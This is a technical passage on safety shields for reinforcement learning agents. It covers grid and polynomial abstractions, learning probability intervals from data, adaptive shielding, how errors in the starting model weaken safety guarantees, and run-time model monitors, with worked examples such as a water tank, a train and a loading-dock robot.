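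Even when only the cells along the border between safe and unsafe states are split, each additional variable increases the number of cells needed. The border is a few points in one dimension, a curve in two, and a surface in three. With five variables, halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells in a uniform grid by 32. Splitting only along the border still multiplies the number of smallest cells by about 16.

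### Too coarse or too large

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, doubted that this approach could work for continuous systems. They argued that the finite abstractions users must supply are typically either too coarse to be useful or have too many states to analyse, and that automatic tools often take hours even for simple systems with four variables.

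The later results support part of this objection. The range between a grid that is too coarse and one that is too large can be narrow. For the following car and the oil pump, a few hundred thousand cells were too few, and the shields that worked needed over a million. The only bouncing ball shield with a full proof took 41 hours, even though it had only two variables. The objection is still strong when a designer insists on a sound grid for a system with sudden events.

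But it is too pessimistic about small systems. Brorholt and colleagues used sampled grids to build shields for every system they tested, usually within an hour, and a good choice of variables reduced one grid to 650 cells. For the pole on the cart, the safety rule concerned only two of the four variables, so a grid with 30 intervals per variable needed only 900 cells. Including all four variables at that resolution would have required 810,000 cells.

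The objection stands for systems with many variables. A grid that splits each of eight variables into 30 intervals has about 656 billion cells. The largest system that Zhu and colleagues tested has 18 variables, and splitting each into only ten intervals would give 10¹⁸ cells.

Their alternative uses formulas instead of cells. They first train a neural network to control the system, then search for a much simpler program that imitates it. For a pendulum that has to stay upright, the program sets the control force to −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the rotation speed. A solver then looks for a polynomial that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases while the program is in control. The condition that the polynomial is at or below zero is the same kind of invariant as the train's, except that a computer finds it. The network's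 action is used if it would keep the polynomial at or below zero in the next state. Otherwise the simple program acts for that step.

Zhu and colleagues found such shields for all 15 of their test systems, including a line of eight cars with 16 variables. For another system, with 18 variables, the search took about ten minutes. The network failed 371 times in tests without the shield and never with it, although about a quarter of the shield's interventions were unnecessary. The method requires equations for the system's motion, and for the pendulum they replaced the non-polynomial terms with approximations.

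Polynomials can be too coarse as well. For the pendulum, the solver found no suitable polynomial of degree 2 within two hours. It found one of degree 4 in 23 seconds, and with degree 8 the shield intervened about a quarter less often than with degree 4. For the eight cars, degrees 2 and 4 both worked, but at degree 8 the problem was so large that the solver again found nothing in two hours.

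## Using data to make the first shield less restrictive

Smaller cells and better coordinates make a shield less restrictive without new information about the environment. If a shield is too strict because nobody knows the probabilities, only data can help. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collected all their data from a simulator before computing a shield. Outside a simulator, an agent that gathers data without a shield may have accidents, so it makes sense to use a first shield from the start and improve it as data come in.

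While the agent acts under the first shield, a program counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state. The program then uses the counts to narrow the intervals in the model and computes a new shield, and the cycle repeats. The train's shield tightened its physical bounds similarly. But the shield influences which data the agent collects. If the shield blocks an action, the agent never tries it, so the action's interval stays wide and the next shield blocks it again.

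### Combining an expert's interval with counts

Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use a method called linearly updating intervals, which can start from an expert's interval. It treats the interval as if the expert had already made n observations. The number n is the prior strength. Suppose the agent now takes the action N times and reaches a certain next state k times. Each bound b on the probability of that next state then becomes

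(n · b + k) / (n + N)

The new bound is a weighted average of the old bound and the observed frequency k/N. If both bounds use the same prior strength n, the interval's width is multiplied by n / (n + N). The program then adds N to n, so later data have less effect.

Each interval has two prior strengths. The program uses the higher one when the data agree with the intervals and the lower one when they don't, so that contradictory data count for more. If any next state of an action occurs more often than its upper bound allows, the program uses the lower strength for all of that action's upper bounds, and it does the same for the lower bounds if any next state occurs less often than its lower bound allows.

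The robot on the platform shows both cases. Suppose the expert's intervals have prior strengths of 50 and 100, and the robot takes the action 100 times.

| Next state | Expert's interval | Count, data agree | New interval | Count, data conflict | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.01 to 0.05 | 2 | 0.015 to 0.035 | 10 | 0.055 to 0.083 |
| Edge | 0.1 to 0.3 | 14 | 0.12 to 0.22 | 20 | 0.15 to 0.233 |
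| Centre | 0.6 to 0.9 | 84 | 0.72 to 0.87 | 70 | 0.65 to 0.767 |

In the first case, all the frequencies lie within the expert's intervals, so the upper bound for "bad" becomes (100 × 0.05 + 2) / 200 = 0.035. If the risk from the edge is still 0.2, the worst-case risk of the action falls from 0.11 to 0.079. The observed frequencies themselves give a risk of 0.048, just within the limit of 0.05. The robot would need 3,000 observations with these frequencies before a robust shield allowed the action.

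In the second case, the robot falls 10% of the time, although the expert's upper bound was 5%. The upper bounds therefore use the lower strength, and the bound for "bad" becomes (50 × 0.05 + 10) / 150 = 0.083. The higher strength would have given 0.075. An interval can widen when the data are few and contradict the expert's bounds. If the robot had taken the action ten times and reached "bad" twice, "edge" twice and "centre" six times, the interval for "bad" would have become 0.027 to 0.075.

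The intervals eventually converge to the true probabilities if the agent keeps trying every action and the environment does not change. But Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true probabilities after a finite number of observations. In the second case, the new upper bound of 8.3% is still below the observed 10%. New data can even make an expert's correct interval wrong. If the true probability of "bad" is 4% and the robot happens to fall only once in 100 attempts, the upper bound drops to 3%.

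In return, the method needs less data. Suppose an expert knows only the graph, and every interval runs from almost 0 to almost 1, with prior strengths of 5 and 10. If an accident never occurs in 100 samples of an action, the upper bound on its probability is at most about 9%. By comparison, the Hoeffding margin in the earlier model with 1,000 transitions was 23 percentage points.

A single observation almost always conflicts with the intervals, because it gives one next state a frequency of 100% and the others 0%. Suilen and colleagues therefore group the observations and update the model only when the count for some action in some state has doubled.

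They tested the method on six small problems, repeating each experiment 100 times. It was the first to find an optimal policy in all of them, although Hoeffding intervals did about equally well in two. It also adapted when they suddenly swapped the transition probabilities, as long as they capped the prior strengths so that old data could not outweigh new data. However, their agent explored without a shield, following the policy that looked best under optimistic assumptions. This learns a model efficiently but does nothing to prevent accidents during learning.

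### Shielding while the agent learns

In their 2026 study of adaptive shielding, Brorholt and colleagues shield the agent during this learning. Their starting model is the transition graph without probabilities. Every episode begins in the same initial state, so the agent cannot jump to a state of its choice to collect samples.

In the standard setting, the model uses linearly updating intervals with prior strengths of 5 and 10. The robust shield allows an action if its worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action meets this limit, the shield allows the safest one and any others whose risk is within one percentage point of it. The program updates the model and the shield every 1,000 episodes.

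Brorholt and colleagues ran 21 settings in all, each 100 times. The table gives the averages for the final policy in the standard setting.

| Environment | States | Task | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Keep a vertical distance from a plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 400 | Walk around a predator without slipping towards it | 5.27 | 4.4% |
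| Sinkholes | 400 | Cross slippery ground with holes to reach one of several goals | 57.05 | 3.7% |
| Crossroads | 202 | Choose a safe road or a dangerous one with a higher reward, then follow it for 100 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in | 8.27 | 4.0% |

They compared these agents with an unshielded agent and with one whose shield knew the true probabilities. In the gravity environment, the unshielded agent earned 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe, even though it received a large penalty for each violation. The agent whose shield knew the true probabilities earned 19.86, with 4.5% of its episodes unsafe. The adaptive shield was therefore about as safe as that shield, but its agent earned less than half as much. In most environments, the two shields also led to about the same number of violations during training.

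The 8.3% in the aircraft environment shows that the 5% limit is not a guarantee. It applies to one decision at a time, and the fallback rule can allow actions that exceed it.

### Why the first shield finds everything unsafe

Before the agent has collected any data, the adversary in the worst-case calculation can make a slip almost certain at each of the next 100 steps. If a series of slips could lead from a state to an accident, every action in that state exceeds the 5% limit, and the shield must use its fallback rule.

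The fallback rule compares actions with one another. If every action has a computed risk close to 100%, most may be within a percentage point of the safest. The first shield can therefore be much less strict than expected from its pessimistic model, but it then gives little protection.

The model improved most at the first update, and the new shield was usually very different from the old one. In three environments, reward then dropped for a while because the agent had learned to act under the old shield. After one or two updates, the shields in most environments could usually find actions within the 5% limit. The aircraft environment took longest because the other plane moves at random, so the agent needs more data to learn its behaviour.

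The best interval between shield updates varied between environments, and updating more often did not always help. In the antlion environment, updates every 250 episodes gave an average reward of −10.74 and 9.7% unsafe episodes, while updates every 1,500 episodes gave 6.17 and 3.7%. In the sinkholes environment, the reward was highest with updates every 500 episodes. In the gravity environment, raising the interval from 250 to 2,000 episodes increased the reward from −2.32 to 12.92 but increased the share of unsafe episodes from 0.0% to 8.2%.

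### Five ways to estimate the model

Brorholt and colleagues compared linearly updating intervals with Hoeffding intervals and tested a robust and an optimistic shield with each. A fifth version used a single estimate for each probability instead of an interval.

Robust shields with Hoeffding intervals had the most trouble getting past the fallback stage. Hoeffding intervals need more data, so they sometimes stayed too wide for any action to meet the limit. Optimistic shields blocked an action only once the data showed it was dangerous.

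The single estimates performed poorly on average. In the antlion environment, the agent using them almost never left the area around its starting point. One likely reason is that the estimates start as if each possible outcome had already occurred nine times. If an action can lead to a slip or a normal step, and the agent takes it 100 times without slipping, the estimated probability of a slip is still 9/118, or 7.6%. Over a long horizon, this makes most routes look too dangerous.

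Robust shields led to safer policies than optimistic ones except in the aircraft environment. There, the agent found an imperfect route early and used it often, which narrowed the intervals along that route. Other routes still had wide intervals, so the robust shield assigned them a higher risk.

For example, suppose the familiar route has a true risk of 8% and a worst-case estimate of 9%, while a better route has a true risk of 3% but a worst-case estimate of 40%. Both estimates exceed the 5% limit, so the robust shield falls back on the familiar route and blocks the better one. The agent then never collects the data that would show the better route is safer. Pessimism about unknown actions makes an agent safer only if the known alternative is safe. An optimistic shield might estimate the better route's risk at 1% and allow it.

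### Letting the agent explore outside the shield

To escape this trap, Brorholt and colleagues give the agent a 5% chance at each step of bypassing the shield and picking at random from all actions. A robust shield treats untried actions the same way as actions the data have shown to be risky, and random exploration can provide the data needed to distinguish them.

They also tested a version in which random actions had to obey the shield. That agent eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. In some environments the first route was good enough and the restriction made little difference. In the antlion and gravity environments, it kept the agent from discovering better routes.

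However, the shield no longer controls every action during training. In an episode of 100 steps, the agent makes about five random choices that the shield does not check, and the chance that it makes none is only 0.6%. This may be acceptable if a violation would damage a wheel, but not if it would make aircraft collide. Brorholt and colleagues suggest directing the random choices towards actions with little data, which could yield more information for the same risk. They also suggest starting with an optimistic shield and making it stricter during training.

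### A danger beyond the horizon

A well-estimated model does not help if the shield checks too few steps ahead. Brorholt and colleagues varied the horizon from 6 to 200 steps, and this had the greatest effect in two environments.

| Horizon | Crossroads reward | Crossroads unsafe episodes | Gravity reward | Gravity unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
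| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, the agent makes one decision and then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. With every horizon up to 75, it took the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 100, it took the safe road, and no episodes were unsafe.

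The danger is probably mostly towards the end of the road. A constant risk of about 0.5% per step would also add up to 40.1% over 100 steps, but the risk over a horizon of 25 would then be 12%, well above the limit. With a shorter horizon, the shield detects the danger only when the agent is already on the road and can no longer choose the other one.

In the gravity environment, the agent became gradually safer but earned less reward with each extension of the horizon. The horizon made little difference in the other three environments, such as the aircraft environment, where episodes last only 20 steps. A designer should therefore choose a horizon long enough to cover the time between a decision and its last possible consequence. An expert may be able to read that time off the graph before collecting any data.

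### Refining the states as well as the probabilities

The models so far have a fixed set of states, and data change only the probabilities. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) also let the set of states grow. They start from a model with infinitely many states, compute the shield from a finite abstraction of it, and refine both while the system runs.

The example is a traffic light. A state records the number of cars waiting on each of four roads and the controller's latest command. A queue has no fixed maximum length, so the abstraction caps the number of cars it counts. With a cap of 3, the model treats three, four and twenty waiting cars as the same. If the program later observes a longer queue, it raises the cap for that road to the length of the longest queue seen.

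This shield tries to balance the queues in the two directions and incurs a penalty whenever it overrides the controller. It is not a safety shield in the sense used elsewhere, since no rule forbids a long queue. It chooses the policy with the lowest average penalty, so it does not limit the probability of an accident. But it has the same problem of a coarse and outdated model.

The program estimates the probabilities from counts that give older observations less weight. Each possible next state starts with the same count. After each observation, the program multiplies all the counts for that state and action by a factor λ below 1, then adds 1 to the count of the observed next state. Pranger and colleagues give an example with 162 possible next states, initial counts of 1, and λ = 0.9. After one observation, the observed next state has a count of 1.9 and the others have 0.9, so its estimated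 probability is about 1.3%, compared with about 0.6% for each of the others.

In the first experiment, 1.5 cars per second arrived at a single crossing, evenly spread over its lanes. After 500 seconds, the share arriving on one road rose to 65%. The controller kept giving each direction 20 seconds of green, and long queues built up. The shields reduced the total waiting time by orders of magnitude.

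All the shields began with a cut-off of 3, so the largest imbalance they could represent was three cars, while the penalty for overriding the controller was 5, 7 or 9. The shields with the higher penalties hardly intervened until several updates had raised the cut-offs. With a penalty of 5, the cut-offs for the four roads had reached 8, 7, 11 and 4 after 4,500 seconds. The coarse safety model made the shields too passive here because it could not represent how large the imbalance had become, although coarse models usually make shields too strict.

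In a second experiment, Pranger and colleagues simulated part of Helsinki and blocked a section of highway for 5,000 seconds, which sent its traffic onto smaller roads. Separate shields at six junctions again cut waiting times by orders of magnitude. The shields can be updated frequently because the computation took only 0.2 seconds with a cut-off of 10 and 15 seconds with a cut-off of 30. An earlier method, which treated the controller as an adversary, took more than ten minutes with a cut-off of 9 and did not finish within 15 minutes with a cut-off of 10.

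The fading counts suit traffic better than they would suit rare accidents. The experiments used λ = 0.3, at which the most recent observation of a state and action soon makes up about 70% of the estimate. An accident five observations earlier would contribute only about 0.2%. Discounting old observations this quickly can help a traffic shield adapt to a changing rush hour, and other values of λ made little difference to the waiting times. In a safety shield, it would remove nearly all of an accident's effect on the estimate long before another accident was likely.

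### Starting without a model

Other methods learn the states and the transition graph as well. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) start with a one-state model and a shield that allows every action. After every 1,000 episodes, a program arranges all the recorded runs in a tree, where runs that begin alike share a branch. It then merges points in the tree if the data show no significant difference between what happened after them. This produces an MDP, which the program uses to compute the next shield.

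During training, the shield treats untried actions as leaving the agent's safety unchanged. The agent can therefore reach these actions through random exploration while still obeying the shield. For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues suggest assuming instead that every untried action leads to a violation.

They tested the method on 24 slippery grid worlds with pits, with 30 training runs of 30,000 episodes each. In the medium-sized worlds of one type, the agents at first fell into pits in nearly every episode. Those with a learned shield started to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and those without one took about twice as long. In the two largest worlds of this type, the unshielded agents were still not reaching the goal consistently at the end of training. In another type, where the pits were farther from the best routes, the shield made hardly any difference.

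The method still relies on some prior knowledge. The designer supplies a function that identifies the terrain the agent is on and which neighbouring squares contain pits. From this information alone, an expert could have written a rule against stepping directly into a pit, available from the first episode. Instead, the rule was learned from the agent's falls. Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that the agent needs to experience some violations before the shield can learn to prevent them.

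In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) learn an automaton without probabilities and compute the shield by solving a safety game. They too treat untried actions as safe. Their program merges two states only if the recorded runs contain a long enough sequence of matching behaviour from both, because careless merging early in training could make the shield block harmless actions.

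The learned shield reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour in all seven test environments, by about 77% in a car race. In a grid world where a robot had to avoid another robot, the number fell only from about 6,996 to 5,623. The final policy there was safe in 73% of episodes, compared with 80% without a shield. Waga and colleagues suggest that the shield had wrongly generalized from some bad experiences and blocked useful exploration. They prove that the agent is safe once the learned automaton includes all the real behaviour, but the agent may break the rule many times before then.

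One of their tests, a version of the water tank, shows how many violations prior knowledge can prevent. Without a shield, the agent let the tank run empty or overflow, or switched the valve too often, in about 1,884 training episodes on average. A shield learned from scratch can reduce this number, but it cannot prevent the first violation, because it has no basis for blocking an action until something has gone wrong. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed from limits on the inflow and outflow prevents every violation from the first episode, as long as those limits are correct.

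## How errors in the starting model weaken the guarantee

Limits like those on the tank's inflow and outflow can be set too loose or too tight. If they are too loose, the model is coarse, meaning that it includes everything the real environment can do plus some behaviour that never happens. The shield then restricts the agent more than necessary but still keeps it safe. If the limits are too tight, the model is wrong because it excludes something the real environment can do, and the proof of safety no longer applies.

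Suppose a robot works on a loading dock with five cells in a row and a drop after cell 5. The expert lists one possible result of "forward", a move of one cell, so the shield blocks "forward" only in cell 5. If the expert adds a roll of two cells as a precaution, the shield also blocks "forward" in cell 4. If the robot never rolls two cells, the only drawback is that it cannot reach cell 5. But if the robot sometimes rolls two cells and the expert left this out, the shield allows "forward" in cell 4 and the robot can fall.

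### Kinds of error

The dock is an example of a missing transition. Wrong probabilities matter only if the shield allows some risk. If the limit is a 5% risk of a fall and the model's estimate for a ramp is 3%, the shield allows the ramp even if the real risk is 8%.

A missing variable makes errors occur together. On a wet day, the corridor model without a wetness variable underestimates the chance of a slide by 17.1 percentage points at every step, so the errors do not cancel out during the run.

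A parameter can also lie outside its assumed range. The tank's designers assumed an inflow of at most 2 litres per second, and their shield allows the agent to open the valve at 93 litres. If a new pump delivers 2.5 litres per second and nobody draws water, the tank gains 7.5 litres during the three seconds the valve must stay open. The level reaches 100.5 litres and the tank overflows. An inflow of 2.3 litres per second would not make the tank overflow, because the shield's rule leaves a margin by treating any level above 99 litres as an overflow.

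Finally, the shield may misidentify the current state even if the model is correct. If the tank's gauge reads one litre too high, the shield treats the tank as holding 4 litres when it holds only 3, and allows the agent to close the valve. Three seconds later the tank can be empty while the gauge shows 1 litre, and every reading along the way fits the model.

### How errors in probabilities add up

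One can calculate a limit on the effect of wrong probabilities. Let ε be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the model's distribution over next states and the true one. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) bounds the effect of such errors by tracking the overlap, the part of the probability on which two distributions agree. The overlap is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and it always adds up to 1 with the total variation distance. If the model gives a slip a probability of 1% and the true probability is 2%, the overlap is 0.01 + 0.98 = 0.99 and the total variation distance is 0.01.

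Now fix a policy and compare whole runs. In the first step, the model and reality share at least 1 − ε of the probability. At least the same fraction of this shared part remains shared after the second step, and so on, so after h steps they still share at least (1 − ε)ʰ. The shared part contributes equally to the violation probability in both. In the worst case, all the rest leads to a violation in reality and to none in the model. Therefore

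| real risk − modelled risk | ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ʰ ≤ hε

The table shows the largest possible error in the violation probability, in percentage points.

| ε | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.6 | 63 | over 99.9 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.5 |

This bound is the best possible from ε and h alone. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that reaches it exactly. In a simple case, a robot never falls in the model but has a 1% chance of falling at each step in reality. After 100 steps, the modelled risk is 0 and the real one is 63%. The simpler bound hε is fine for short runs but becomes meaningless for long ones. With ε = 0.01 and 200 steps, it allows an error of 200 percentage points.

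A designer can use the bound to choose a safety margin. Suppose the total risk over 100 steps must stay below 5% and ε is at most 0.0001. The error in the total risk is then at most one percentage point, so a shield that keeps the modelled risk of the whole run below 4% is enough.

Choosing the policy that looks safest in the model can double the error, because the model may underestimate that policy's risk and overestimate the risk of a safer one. Lobel and Parr prove this factor of two for rewards, and the same argument works for risk.

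In practice, ε is hard to know. Brorholt and colleagues measured the total variation distance between their learned models and the truth, but they averaged it over all states and actions, whereas the bound depends on the largest value. An average of 0.01 could mean a small error everywhere or a completely wrong distribution for one action in a hundred. The average could also overstate the problem, because the agent may rarely visit the states where the model is worst. Brorholt and colleagues note that learning those states precisely isn't desirable, since exploring them is itself risky.

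### The price of a long horizon

Some dangers appear only over a long horizon, but a long horizon can also make the shield's risk estimate unreliable. At the crossroads in Brorholt and colleagues' tests, the agent kept taking the dangerous road until the shield looked 100 steps ahead. But with ε = 0.01, if the modelled risk over 100 steps is 2%, the real risk could be 65%.

To keep the error below five percentage points, ε has to be about 0.005 for 10 steps and 0.0005 for 100. Statistical margins usually shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so a horizon ten times as long needs roughly a hundred times as much data.

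A robust shield also has this problem, but the consequences are safer. Widening its probability intervals replaces a wrong model with a coarse one. Over a long horizon, the worst-case risk it calculates grows, so it blocks actions that may be harmless. By contrast, the shields that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built from observed frequencies often broke their safety limits.

Spork and colleagues report a bound that is more useful for tasks that end quickly. Even over unlimited time, the error is at most ε multiplied by the expected number of steps until the run either reaches a given event or can no longer reach it. For a shield, this event is a violation. If a delivery robot takes 20 steps on average to either fall or park where it cannot fall, ε = 0.001 gives an error of at most two percentage points.

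The guarantee requires the model to be right about which states can still lead to a violation. Otherwise, even tiny errors in the transition probabilities can greatly change the probability of a violation. Spork and colleagues describe three states whose transition probabilities differ by at most ε, but whose probabilities of ever reaching a certain goal are 0, ½ and 1. Similarly, suppose a robot moves with probability ε at each step and otherwise stays where it is. It will eventually move, so a model in which it moves to a safe place is completely wrong about the outcome if the robot actually goes over an edge.

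### When the shield is supposed to rule out accidents

A shield from a safety game is meant to make violations impossible in a run of any length. If the model is missing a transition, any ε above zero breaks this guarantee. If the robot on the dock rolls two cells once in 1,000 moves, the model's error is 0.001. But over 1,000 forward moves from cell 4, the chance of at least one fall is 63%, and it approaches 100% as the robot makes more of these moves. The designer may be unable to calculate this risk, because a transition graph contains no probabilities.

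One missing transition can also make many states look safe. Suppose a one-way tunnel of 50 cells leads to a chamber where the roof may fall whatever the robot does. If the graph includes the roof fall, the safety game deletes the chamber, then the last cell of the tunnel, then the one before it, and so on back to the first cell, so the shield blocks the entrance. If the graph omits the roof fall, the shield lets the robot enter the tunnel, where it can no longer avoid the danger.

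Carr and colleagues construct shields that avoid bad states even if the model includes transitions that don't exist in the real environment. But they say that constructing a shield with the same hard guarantee is generally impossible if the model may be missing real transitions.

### A train with overestimated brakes

When a model relies on physical bounds, the size of the error in a bound determines how far the system can exceed the safe limit. Suppose a train is travelling at 20 m/s and the model assumes it can brake at 1.2 m/s², but the brakes achieve only 1.0 m/s². The train needs 200 m to stop instead of the predicted 167 m, so a shield that waits until the last moment the model allows will let it overrun by about 33 m.

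After one second of acceleration, which covers 20.5 m, the train is moving at 21 m/s. According to the model, it then needs 441 / 2.4 = 183.75 m to stop, so the shield lets the train accelerate 204.25 m before the end of the cleared track. In reality the train needs 241 m from that point, including the second of acceleration. Even if the shield brakes fully from the next decision onwards, the train passes the end of the cleared track at about 8.6 m/s and stops 36.75 m beyond it.

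If V is the speed when braking begins, the overshoot is

V²/2 · (1/B_true − 1/B_model)

For a train that starts braking at 40 m/s instead of 20, the same error in the brakes gives an overshoot of 140 m. An error of only 1% in the braking rate gives an overshoot of about 2 m at 20 m/s, which a few metres of extra track would absorb. A similar margin may not be possible when the model is missing a transition, because the robot that rolls off the dock falls the whole way.

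### Tests with deliberately wrong constants

Control engineers often call shields that correct continuous actions, such as steering, "safety filters". Some have tested these filters with the wrong physical constants. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) independently varied a vehicle's actual tyre grip and the grip value used in its filter, both between 0.52 and 1.32, with 30 trials for each of the 81 combinations.

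When the assumed grip matched the actual grip, the vehicle completed every trial. It also stayed in its corridor when the two differed by up to about 0.10, but violations rose quickly at larger differences. With an actual grip of 0.92, violations occurred in 43% of trials when the assumed grip was 0.20 too high and in 40% when it was 0.20 too low. At a difference of 0.30, the rate was roughly 90% in both directions.

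Underestimating the grip was almost as dangerous as overestimating it. A train with better brakes than expected stops early, but a vehicle with more grip than expected responds differently to steering, and the filter's cautious corrections can push it out of the corridor. Because the filter used a single value for the grip, setting that value too low made its model wrong, whereas a coarse model would have allowed for every value in a range that included the real one.

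Results were more encouraging in *Learning When to Act* (2026), where an agent chose how long to wait between control updates and a shield imposed the shortest wait when it predicted trouble. When a pendulum had 30% less mass than the model assumed, the shield intervened on about 30% of steps, and all 100 episodes stayed stable. With 30% more mass, it intervened on only 5% of steps. The shield probably did well because frequent updates help whatever the mass is. The train's brakes also work whatever the model assumes, but its shield applies them too late.

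*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) lowered the friction from the assumed 1.0 to 0.85 and then 0.70. At 0.85, the planner was unsafe in 3 of 16 obstacle layouts without the filter and in none with it. At 0.70, it was unsafe in 7 without the filter and 1 with it. Sixteen layouts are too few for a firm conclusion, and even the larger difference, at 0.70, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

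All three studies tested their filters by changing one physical constant. These tests show how much error a particular filter can tolerate, but not how well a shield works when its model omits an entire kind of event.

### When the environment leaves the model

With the stronger pump, the tank's level could rise from 93.6 to 96.1 litres in one second. That is a jump of three cells, but the abstraction allows at most two. Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour the abstraction doesn't allow as a win for the agent in the safety game.

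They need this convention because the opponent could otherwise win by making impossible moves, such as emptying the full tank at once. The game would then have no winning region, and the shield would block everything. With the convention, the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the sequence of readings and actions cannot break the safety rule unless it also departs from the abstraction.

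However, the impossible observation leads to a special state from which the agent always wins, and the shield allows every action that leads to a winning state. If an engineer implements the construction literally, the shield therefore allows every action from then on. The tank's shield would stop guarding against an empty tank after an unexpected observation near the top, even though its limit on the outflow was still correct. A designer who wants protection to continue has to add a run-time check and a fallback.

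The departure from the model may also come too late to serve as a warning. On the dock, the robot may go over the edge the first time it rolls two cells. With the faulty gauge, the readings stay consistent with the model even while the tank runs dry.

### Models that language models write

An expert who finds modelling laborious may ask a language model to turn a plain description into a formal one. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat et al., 2026) tested how well language models do this in TLA+, a language for specifying a system's states and steps. A model checker went through all the reachable states to test whether each specification had the required properties. The strongest language model wrote a correct specification 16% of the time, or 26% when it also received the names used in the interface. All the language models wrote valid TLA+ far more often than they wrote a correct specification.

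*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 30 language models and found that at most 26.6% of the specifications were valid and 8.6% correct. For PDDL, a language for planning problems, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that over 96% of the outputs were valid but only 25% to 34% were correct. These rates vary with the test, and newer language models probably do better. The gap between valid and correct still matters for shield designers, because a program that computes shields will accept any valid model, even an incorrect one.

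Errors in the model are hard to find for the same reason that the model is hard to write. According to the survey, checking a model for correctness requires a formal model that already represents the domain correctly, and a new domain has none. Checking only that the model satisfies some safety properties isn't enough for a shield, because removing behaviour from a model can never break a safety property. A model that omits a real danger may therefore pass the check more easily than one that includes it.

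Comparable measurements for human experts are hard to find. The benchmarks also do not distinguish specifications that allow too much behaviour from those that allow too little, although only the second kind would make a shield unsafe.

### Losses with a correct model

A shield can exceed its risk limit even if every probability in its model is right. Heck and colleagues give an example in which the agent faces an unavoidable 10% risk at the end of its run. Before that, it has two chances to take an optional action that also carries a 10% risk. If the limit for the whole run is 20%, taking the action once is acceptable because the total risk is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. At each decision, a shield that considers only future risk calculates 19% and allows the action. An agent that takes it both times has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

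The excess can be much larger. In one experiment, Heck and colleagues gave an agent the task of serving as many requests as possible before its battery ran out. They compared a common type of shield, which blocks any action that raises future risk by more than a fixed amount, with a new shield that limits total risk. Both shields had a perfect model.

| Limit on total risk | Actual risk, common shield | Actions allowed, common shield | Actual risk, new shield | Actions allowed, new shield |
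|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.9% | 100% | 1.0% | 79.2% |
| 5% | 47.9% | 100% | 5.0% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 47.9% | 100% | 9.7% | 90.8% |

The common shield never intervened, so the agent was no safer than without it. A classical shield, which tolerates no avoidable risk, reduced the risk to zero and still allowed 77.1% of the agent's choices.

The new shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through recorded choices one at a time, adding a choice only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The order matters because an unimportant choice added early may leave too little of the allowed risk for a more useful one later. The shield can also learn from the agent's own episodes, but it must change only after an episode ends. Heck and colleagues prove that updating after every step can allow unsafe policies, even if each shield in the sequence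 is safe by itself.

Even with a perfect model, a shield that tolerates some risk cannot always be both safe and maximally permissive, as Heck and colleagues' two-room example showed. More data about the rooms would not help, because the missing information is what the agent would have done in the room it did not enter.

A shield therefore has to assume how the agent would have acted in the other room. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted safely. It never blocks a safe policy, but it allows the disastrous action in both rooms, so the total risk can reach 100%. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst and blocks the disastrous action in both rooms. It is always safe, but it also blocks policies that stay within the limit by taking the disastrous action in only one room.

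If a shielded agent has too many accidents, a designer can calculate its total risk in the shield's own model to find out whether the model or the shield's rule is the cause. If that risk is above the limit, the rule is flawed, and a more accurate model will not fix it. If the risk is within the limit in the model but clearly above it in the real environment, the model is wrong.

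## Detecting a wrong starting model and replacing it

Comparing an agent's accidents with its model's predictions can expose a wrong model, but only after the accidents. A run-time monitor can find some errors sooner by checking after every step whether the model allows what just happened. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) automatically derives such monitors from models written in differential dynamic logic, the logic used in the train's safety proof, and proves the monitors correct.

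### Checking each step against the model

Their example is another water tank. The controller picks a flow f between −1 and 1 litres per second and picks again within ε seconds. To prevent an overflow, f may be at most (m − x)/ε, where x is the water level and m the tank's capacity. If the level is x⁺ after t seconds, the monitor tests whether

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f · t, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

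A leak, a faulty valve or a late controller breaks at least one of these conditions. As long as every step passes, the safety proof applies to the run so far, so the tank has not overflowed.

The model monitor can raise the alarm when the tank holds 50 litres, if the level rises by 0.8 litres in a second when the model predicts 0.5. Monitoring the safety rule itself would be simpler, but it would raise the alarm only when the tank is already overflowing.

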